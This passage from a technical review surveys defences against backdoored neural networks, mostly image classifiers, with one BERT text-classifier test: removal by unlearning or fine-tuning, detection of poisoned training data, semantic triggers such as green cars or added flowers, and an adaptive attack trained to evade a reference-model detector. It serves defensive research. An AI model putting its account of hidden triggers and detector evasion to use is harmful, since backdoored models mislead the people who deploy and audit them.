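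They propose measuring regularity by how well a network predicts a corrupted example's label when that example is left out of training. SSBA would probably score highly, because its backdoor works on photographs the network has never seen. So would a semantic backdoor that works on new green cars. But a high score would not guarantee that Potion works, because a trigger can be predictable without depending on a small set of weights.

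REM adds new channels to the network instead of scoring weights. It trains the original part of the network to stop giving the known poisoned samples their false label, then trains on the whole dataset. During this last stage, it sends all the known poisoned samples through one route in the new channels, and the undiscovered ones should come to rely on that route too. The defender then deletes the new channels. With half the poisoned samples known, the share of poisoned images that received the attacker's label fell from 99% to about 10%, the level expected by chance. These tests used only one trigger, Goel and colleagues' patch.

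Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, removed the need for any of the original training data. The defender adds the suspected trigger to some new images, gives them the attacker's label and trains the network a little further on them. This strengthens the backdoor. The change in the weights then shows roughly which direction to reverse:

θ_new = θ − k(θ_proxy − θ),

where θ holds the original weights, θ_proxy the weights after the extra training and k the strength of the correction. They use the smallest k that lowers the attack success rate (ASR) on the new images to 1% or less. This changes all the weights together, without ranking them by importance.

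Mozafari and colleagues tested the method on patches like those in BadNets, which a defender can easily copy. To copy an SSBA trigger, the defender would need the attacker's encoder and hidden string. A semantic trigger might suit the method better, since anyone who suspects that green cars are the trigger can collect new photographs of them, but Mozafari and colleagues did not test one.

*Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, November 2026) uses rare words, a fixed phrase and an unusual sentence structure as triggers in text. The sentence structure is the closest to a sample-specific trigger, because the words differ from one text to the next. The method adds the suspected trigger to clean texts and trains the model to respond the same way with and without it. It does not use parameter importance either.

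After this training, a BERT model for detecting hate speech still gave the attacker's label to 5.5% of other texts with the rare words and 47.6% of those with the unusual structure. The second figure may reflect ordinary mistakes rather than a surviving backdoor, because restructuring a text can obscure its meaning. The model classified 74.7% of the restructured texts correctly, almost the same as the 74.8% for a model trained without poison.

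### Finding the poison in the first place

Goel and colleagues assume that the defender carefully inspects a random part of the training set. To find 50 of the 500 poisoned images in their CIFAR-10 test, the defender would have to look through about 5,000 images and recognise every poisoned one. For SSD, the defender only needs to pick out the poisoned images, not understand the trigger.

An inspector can recognise a patch-poisoned image by its visible patch and wrong label. In an SSBA image, the inspector may see only the wrong label and mistake it for an ordinary labelling error. If the inspector reports every such image, the known "poison" will also include ordinary errors. A green car labelled "bird" is just as easy to notice, but an attacker may use very few of them. Inspecting a tenth of CIFAR-10 would find about three of its 30 green cars. In clean-label poisoning, the labels are correct,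 so they don't help the inspector find poisoned images.

Automatic methods can search the whole training set. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, start from a single test image that the backdoor has caused the network to misclassify. They estimate how much each training image z contributed to the error on that test image t:

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L is the list of derivatives of the error with respect to the weights, and H the matrix of its second derivatives. They then give the test image a random label, blur or rotate it, and calculate the scores again. The scores of poisoned training images tend to fall after every such change, while those of clean images show no consistent trend. The calculation uses all the weights, but it ranks training images rather than weights.

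The Δ-Influence tests included a BadNets patch and a faint pattern spread over the whole image, each added to 500 CIFAR-10 training images. The table gives the percentage of poisoned images found and, in brackets, the percentage of flagged images that were poisoned.

| Detector | Patch | Faint pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 88.3 (3.6) | 88.3 (1.3) |
| Activation Clustering | 94.9 (2.2) | 99.1 (2.2) |
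| Frequency analysis | 72.3 (8.0) | 3.2 (0.4) |
| Ordinary influence scores | 67.1 (2.8) | 100 (2.9) |
| Δ-Influence | 99.1 (17.6) | 100 (13.3) |

A faint trigger is therefore not always harder for a program to find. Only frequency analysis, which looks for traces that typical triggers leave in an image's fine detail, did far worse on the faint pattern. In the Δ-Influence experiments, removing the flagged images and retraining eliminated the faint backdoor only if nearly all of its images had been found, while the patch backdoor could be removed even when more were missed. On Imagenette, starting from ten misclassified test images instead of one raised the share of flagged images that were poisoned from 49% to 67% for the patch, but only from 26% to 29% for the faint pattern. None of the attacks used a sample-specific or semantic trigger.

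Starting from a known poisoned training image is less reliable than starting from a misclassified test image. In a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found 8.4% of the poisoned images when it started from a training image and 19.4% when it started from a test image. Retraining removed the backdoor only in the second case. A defender who has found a few poisoned images therefore can't count on using them to find the rest.

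In the Δ-Influence tests, SSD removed the backdoors but reduced accuracy considerably when many of the flagged images were clean, while retraining and fine-tuning reduced it only a little. At the precision in the table, Δ-Influence would flag about 3,760 images, most of them clean, to find all 500 with the faint pattern.

SSD's arithmetic may explain this. If only 13.3% of the flagged images are poisoned, the ratio of 40 in the earlier worked example falls to about 6, which is below an α of 10, so SSD would not dampen that weight. The defender could lower α, but SSD would then also dampen weights that are important for ordinary images.

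## Tests of defences on semantic backdoors

The trigger in a semantic backdoor is an ordinary feature of the image, such as a green car, so a defence that looks for an added pattern has nothing to find. A defence that scores neurons is more likely to work if the network has a separate detector for green cars than if it only combines its features for "green" and "car". Few researchers have tested this, and most of the evidence on pruning comes from comparisons in papers that propose other methods.

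### Pruning on unedited photographs

In *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained 14 backdoored networks without editing any images. For each network, they chose a rare feature within one class and mislabelled every training image that showed it. For example, they labelled green cars as frogs, and 8s on a blue background as 3s. The attack success rate (ASR) was between 83% and 100%. They then tried to remove the backdoors with ANP, which deletes neurons that small changes to the weights can activate. Each row of the table covers two backdoors in the same type of network.

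| Network and data | Triggers | ASR after ANP (%) | Change in BA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Green car; striped wall | 14; 67 | −1.0; −1.0 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | Green car; striped wall | 71; 67 | 0.0; −0.5 |
| VGG-11, traffic signs | "Turn left" on dark background; "keep left" on dark background | 0; 0 | −5.1; −1.0 |
| DenseNet, coloured digits | 8 on blue; 2 on black | 0; 21 | −0.1; +1.1 |
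| MobileNetV2, clothing | Striped T-shirt; plaid shirt | 94; 98 | 0.0; 0.0 |
| MobileNet, sign language | A in good light; Z in poor light | 100; 2 | 0.0; −18.7 |
| ShuffleNetV2, Caltech-101 | Black-and-white brain; kangaroo on grass | 100; 100 | 0.0; −0.6 |

Sun and colleagues count six of the 14 backdoors as removed, including the green cars in ResNet-18, which kept an ASR of 14%, and the letter Z, where ANP lowered accuracy by 18.7 points. The ASR fell to about zero with an accuracy loss of roughly 5 points or less for only three backdoors. The blue-background 8 is the clearest success, and it shows that a semantic backdoor can depend on neurons that contribute little to the network's other predictions.

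The type of network could explain ANP's failures just as well as the triggers could. All five backdoors that ANP left untouched were in compact networks designed for devices such as phones. In four of the five cases, accuracy didn't change either, so ANP had probably deleted nothing important, and a different pruning threshold might have worked better. Sun and colleagues did not test ANP on a patch backdoor in the same networks, which would have shown whether it works on them at all.

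The results for green cars are also coarse. Every change in their ASR is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests a test set of only seven photographs. If so, an ASR of 14% means that the model still classified one photograph as a "frog", and 71% means five.

The same comparison includes DFR, which retrains only the last layer. If a backdoor exists only in how that layer combines "green" and "car", retraining it should repair the network. DFR reduced the ASR below 15% in four networks, including the one with striped T-shirts, where ANP had not helped. But ResNet-18 still classified 71% of green cars as frogs. The clean data used for retraining contain no examples that reveal this error, so they provide little training signal to correct it.

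### A patch and a flower

*Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) directly compares its semantic attack, VSSC, with a patch. VSSC uses an image-editing model to add a chosen object, such as a red flower, where it fits naturally in a photograph, so the object's shape, size and position vary. The test used photographs of 15 dog breeds, and the attacker relabelled 5% of the training images as "Maltese dog". The table gives the ASR in per cent for a ResNet-18.

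| Trigger | No defence | After ANP | After Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.6 | 0.0 | 6.1 |
| Red flower | 95.7 | 16.2 | 18.4 |

Both methods removed most of the flower backdoor but left more of it than of the patch backdoor. The gap is modest, at 12 to 16 points, but neither result quite counts as transfer. CLP's results on the same BadNets patch differed by almost 50 points between two studies, so the gap in Wang and colleagues' comparison could also be due to chance variation in training.

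An edited flower is also not quite a natural trigger, because the network might learn traces of the editing. Wang and colleagues photographed dogs with real red flowers and found an ASR of 65%, compared with 95.7% for edited images. The network had therefore largely learned to recognise flowers, but some of the difference may come from editing traces. The pruning tests used edited images, and these traces could be easier to prune than the flower itself.

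None of these researchers tested CLP, RNP or SSD on a semantic trigger. The prediction that CLP should find nothing unusual in a network with the green-car backdoor is therefore untested, as is the idea that SSD could find the responsible weights from a few relabelled photographs.

### SODA: switching neurons on

Sun and colleagues used ANP as a baseline for their defence, SODA, which scores neurons specifically to find semantic backdoors. Their picture of the green-car backdoor resembles the combination argument, with neurons for "green" and "wheels" together pushing the network towards "frog".

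SODA asks how the score for each class would change if a given neuron were more active. For a neuron with output x and a class c with score y, the importance is

CA = |E[y] − E[y when x becomes x + 1]|,

where E is an average over clean images. Adding 1 matters because the neuron may be dormant on every clean image. Deleting a dormant neuron changes nothing, so a score based on deletion would be zero however much the neuron contributes to the backdoor.

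SODA normally examines the last hidden layer. If that layer feeds directly into the class scores, raising a neuron's output by 1 changes the score for class c by the weight connecting the neuron to that class. CA is then the size of that weight, and SODA closely resembles detectors that look for unusual values in a network's final-layer weights.

Each class now has a list of importances, one for each neuron. SODA correlates each class's list with the average list of the other classes and flags a class whose correlation is unusually low. In the network that classifies an 8 on a blue background as a 3, the correlation was 0.45 for 3 and between 0.60 and 0.74 for the other nine digits. By the usual outlier formula, 0.45 is about 4.4 units of spread from the median, which exceeds SODA's limit of 2.

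SODA then looks for the victim class, whose images the attacker relabelled. The network gave "3" a higher score on ordinary 8s, without the blue background, than on any other digit. The shape of an 8 had come to contribute to the score for "3", even though the network still classified ordinary 8s correctly.

These images have no clean counterparts, so Sun and colleagues checked SODA's choice of neurons by comparing triggered and clean images as groups. They called a neuron "guilty" if it stood out on triggered images but not on clean ones. On average, SODA selected 90.3% of the guilty neurons and 26.7% of those that stood out only on clean images. A score based on leaving neurons out selected 63.2% of the guilty neurons and 76.4% of the clean-only ones. Some guilty neurons may respond to something else that the triggered images have in common, such as being cars. Still, these networks did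 contain neurons that stood out only on triggered images, which pruning could target.

SODA detected all 14 backdoors, correctly identified the victim and target classes for each, and flagged none of the seven clean networks. Seven is a small sample, so a detector that wrongly flags a third of clean networks would still pass all seven about 6% of the time. Detection also depended on which layer was scored. In two CIFAR-10 networks, scoring a middle layer revealed only one of the backdoors, and scoring a shallow layer revealed neither.

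To remove a backdoor, SODA makes up to 100 imitation triggered images by altering clean images of the victim class until the network assigns them to the target class with high confidence. It then fine-tunes only the weights connected to the suspicious neurons, using the imitations with their correct labels and 5% of the clean training data. The ASR fell to zero in all 14 networks, and accuracy fell by 2 points on average and 4.9 at most.

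This repair has two advantages over ANP. It can change what a "green" neuron contributes to "frog" without deleting the neuron, and the imitation images expose an error that training can correct. However, it depends on first finding the right pair of classes.

Two older detectors did worse on the same networks. K-Arm, which searches for a small pattern that changes the model's answer, flagged seven of the 14 backdoored networks and three of the seven clean ones. It never identified the right pair of classes. The method in *EX-RAY* (2021) checks whether a reconstructed trigger merely reproduces the natural difference between two classes. It does this by looking for the smallest set of internal features that separates two groups of images. It assigned an attack probability above 50% to nine of the backdoored networks and none of the clean ones. *EX-RAY* also describes the method as promising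 for composite backdoors, but Sun and colleagues' test included none.

### Trees among the frogs

SODA's perfect record did not survive a test on a different kind of semantic backdoor. Berta and colleagues added a foreign group of images to one class, such as trees to "frog". For each main test, they trained 14 clean and 14 poisoned networks and measured detection with Youden's J:

J = hit rate + share of clean models correctly passed − 1.

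If a detector flags 12 of the 14 poisoned models and wrongly flags one of the 14 clean ones, J is 12/14 + 13/14 − 1 = 0.79. A perfect detector scores 1. Guessing scores 0 on average, and a detector that calls every model clean always scores 0. Each additional correct answer adds about 0.07.

The table compares J on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. In adversarial training, the network learns from images slightly changed to make it misclassify them. For these results, Berta and colleagues limited the change to 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on Imagenette.

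| Detector | CIFAR-10, standard | CIFAR-10, adversarial | Imagenette, standard | Imagenette, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Arm | 0.36 | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DFTND | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – |
| SCALE-UP, best variant | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| SODA | 0.07 | 0.64 | – | – |
| EX-RAY, best variant | – | – | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Reference models, ordinary test images | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

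The last row shows Berta and colleagues' own method, which classified 26 of the 28 standard CIFAR-10 models correctly, compared with 15 for SODA. Random guessing would match or beat K-Arm's 0.36 about 4% of the time, so even this modest score is weak evidence that K-Arm can detect these backdoors.

Some of the low scores depend on how Berta and colleagues applied the detectors. DFTND, which looks for a class that perturbations reach unusually easily, classified every CIFAR-10 model as clean. Its highest score was 14.22, far below its default threshold of 100, so a lower threshold might have separated some of the models. SCALE-UP was designed to flag individual images whose predicted label stays the same when their pixel values are multiplied. Berta and colleagues combined its scores over many images and treated it more favourably than DFTND by choosing the threshold that worked best on the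 models being tested.

SODA also ran with the best of its recommended settings, so poor tuning is a less likely explanation for its 0.07. The backdoors also differ. Unlike green cars, the trees are not an exception to any existing class, so there is no victim class. The "frog" class becomes broader, and its final weights may look no more unusual than those of any other class.

SODA searches for one outlying class, so it also does worse when every class is poisoned. When Berta and colleagues poisoned all ten classes at once, its J on adversarially trained networks fell from 0.64 to 0.21. This weakness can't explain the score of 0.07, because the networks in that test had only one poisoned class. It is also unclear why adversarial training helped SODA so much.

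EX-RAY shows a similar gap between the two kinds of backdoor. With a cutoff of 50%, its results in Sun and colleagues' test correspond to a J of 0.64, compared with at most 0.21 on Imagenette. The cutoff explains only part of this gap, because J in Sun and colleagues' test would still be 0.50 at the 80% cutoff that Berta and colleagues used. The datasets and networks also differed.

### Comparing a suspect with clean models

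The method that did best on the foreign groups does not score neurons or weights. Berta and colleagues designed it for a consumer-protection authority that poses as a customer and asks a company to train a model. The authority supplies the data and the training recipe, then trains its own clean and poisoned models for comparison.

To compare the company's model with a clean one, the authority runs both on the same images. If z₁ and z₂ are the lists of class scores that they give one image, the distance is

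d = 1 − (z₁·z₂) / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖).

If one model gives two classes scores of (3, 4) and the other gives them (4, 3), d is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. The authority calculates how much d varies across the images, repeats this for every clean reference model, and takes the median. A model is suspicious if the median is above a threshold the authority set using its own clean and poisoned models.

The images in the table were ordinary test images with no trees. The poisoned models classified them as accurately as the clean models did, but most of the poisoned models could still be identified by the pattern of their scores. For example, a network that has learned to call trees frogs might give a deer standing in a wood a slightly higher "frog" score than a clean network would. This kind of semantic backdoor evidently affects how the network handles ordinary images, which fits the idea that the backdoor shares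 features with the normal task.

Much of the advantage comes from having reference models at all. When Berta and colleagues used an older similarity measure, ModelDiff, in the same procedure, it scored 0.79 on standard CIFAR-10 models. They chose their preferred distance after comparing many combinations on these same models, so the main results are somewhat optimistic. Further tests gave a J of 1.00 for a wide ResNet and a vision transformer, and 0.86 for a newer convolutional network. On a face dataset, ordinary test images gave only 0.50, while training images gave 0.71.

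A company that knows about the test can try to evade it. In the adaptive test, the company trained a clean model, then trained a poisoned copy with a penalty for scoring ordinary images differently from the clean model. This made ordinary test images less useful, though the strongest penalties also weakened the backdoor. Berta and colleagues got better results with artificial images that the suspect model confidently assigns to a class but represents differently from real members of that class. For a model trained to classify fruit and vegetables as horses, some of these images looked like fruit.

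A further test mixed ordinary and adaptive attacks on Imagenette and used 180 reference models. The artificial images gave a J of 0.72, compared with 0.48 for ordinary test images. K-Arm scored 0.00, and the two versions of EX-RAY scored −0.04 and 0.08.

The method requires the authority to have the clean training data and know the training recipe, but someone who downloads a finished model usually has neither. Preparing the reference models also takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, although the authority can reuse them. The comparison detects any departure from the recipe, so a company that stopped training early to save money could look as if it had inserted a backdoor.

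### Fine-tuning against sunglasses, tattoos and masks

Detecting a backdoor does not remove it. Apart from SODA, the main attempt to remove semantic backdoors is Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense (PGBD). Amula, Samavedam and colleagues tested it on face recognition in *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense via Activation Space Manipulation*. They present it as the first defence against semantic attacks, although SODA came earlier.

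PGBD works with the average internal response to each class, which it calls a prototype. Let P_c be the prototype of an ordinary class and P_t that of the target. A trigger has to move the network's response roughly in the direction

V = P_t − P_c.

PGBD fine-tunes the network on clean images while penalising movement in this direction. The loss is

L = L₀ + λ·cos(∇L_p, V),

where L₀ is the usual classification error, L_p the squared distance between an image's internal response and its own prototype, ∇L_p the direction in which that distance grows fastest, and λ the strength of the penalty. The method needs no copy of the trigger and does not rank neurons, so the backdoor can be spread over many of them.

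Amula and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten celebrities. The sunglasses were in real photographs, while a Snapchat filter added the tattoo and several filters added the masks. The table gives the remaining ASR, with BA in brackets, both in per cent.

| Defence | Sunglasses | Tattoo | Masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2 (93.3) | 72.1 (78.4) | 99.7 (69.2) |
| Fine-tuning | 74.5 (98.3) | 31.9 (92.3) | 21.1 (73.1) |
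| FT-SAM | 26.0 (89.4) | 9.2 (92.3) | 48.2 (75.9) |
| PGBD | 5.0 (71.7) | 2.4 (86.5) | 3.3 (63.5) |

PGBD was the only one of these methods to reduce the success rates of all three backdoors to 5% or less, but it lowered the sunglasses network's accuracy by 21.7 points. That result still gets 0.86 out of 1 on Amula and colleagues' combined score. The tattoo network's accuracy rose by 14 points after plain fine-tuning, so it was probably not fully trained when the defences were applied.

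The main comparison includes no pruning method. The closest method to the importance-based defences is FT-SAM, which tries to shrink unusually large weights. It worked best on the tattoo, which always has the same design, and left more of the backdoor when the trigger varied. On a BadNets patch, FT-SAM left an ASR of 1.7% or less on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs, but 67.5% on Tiny ImageNet. Because it can also fail on a patch, the small size of the face dataset could explain its weaker result on sunglasses as much as the trigger does.

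PGBD also needs to know the target class. Amula and colleagues identify it with Neural Cleanse, which they regard as reliable, but Neural Cleanse did not identify the right target for any of Sun and colleagues' 14 semantic backdoors. A version of PGBD that treats each class in turn as the target avoids this problem. It reduced the ASR of the sunglasses backdoor to 1.7%, with a BA of 63.3%.

### Removing the object from the picture

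Another defence removes the trigger, such as a flower, from the image and leaves the network unchanged. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents TRIM, which divides an image into regions, repaints them one at a time and checks whether the model's answer changes. It then repaints all the regions where repainting changed the answer and classifies the resulting image. TRIM needs no access to the network's weights.

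On ten ImageNet classes, TRIM reduced the ASR of the VSSC attack from 91.6% to 5.1% and BA from 84.2% to 78.7%. For a BadNets patch on the same dataset, it reduced the ASR from 96.0% to 6.0% and BA from 85.1% to 78.7%. By these figures, TRIM works against both the patch and the added object. Three other defences that work on the input left the ASR of VSSC at 36% to 59%.

This success depends on the trigger being a separate object. TRIM ignores regions that cover more than a quarter of the image, because they probably show the main subject. It would therefore miss a trigger such as the colour of a large car. If a tree filled the picture, painting over it would leave nothing to classify.

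In text, the trigger may be a meaning that many words can express. SemInv, which Berta and colleagues mention among related defences, detects backdoored language models by reconstructing a trigger under constraints on its meaning. Like K-Arm, it searches for the trigger rather than ranking the weights that respond to it. None of the pruning tests on semantic triggers used text.
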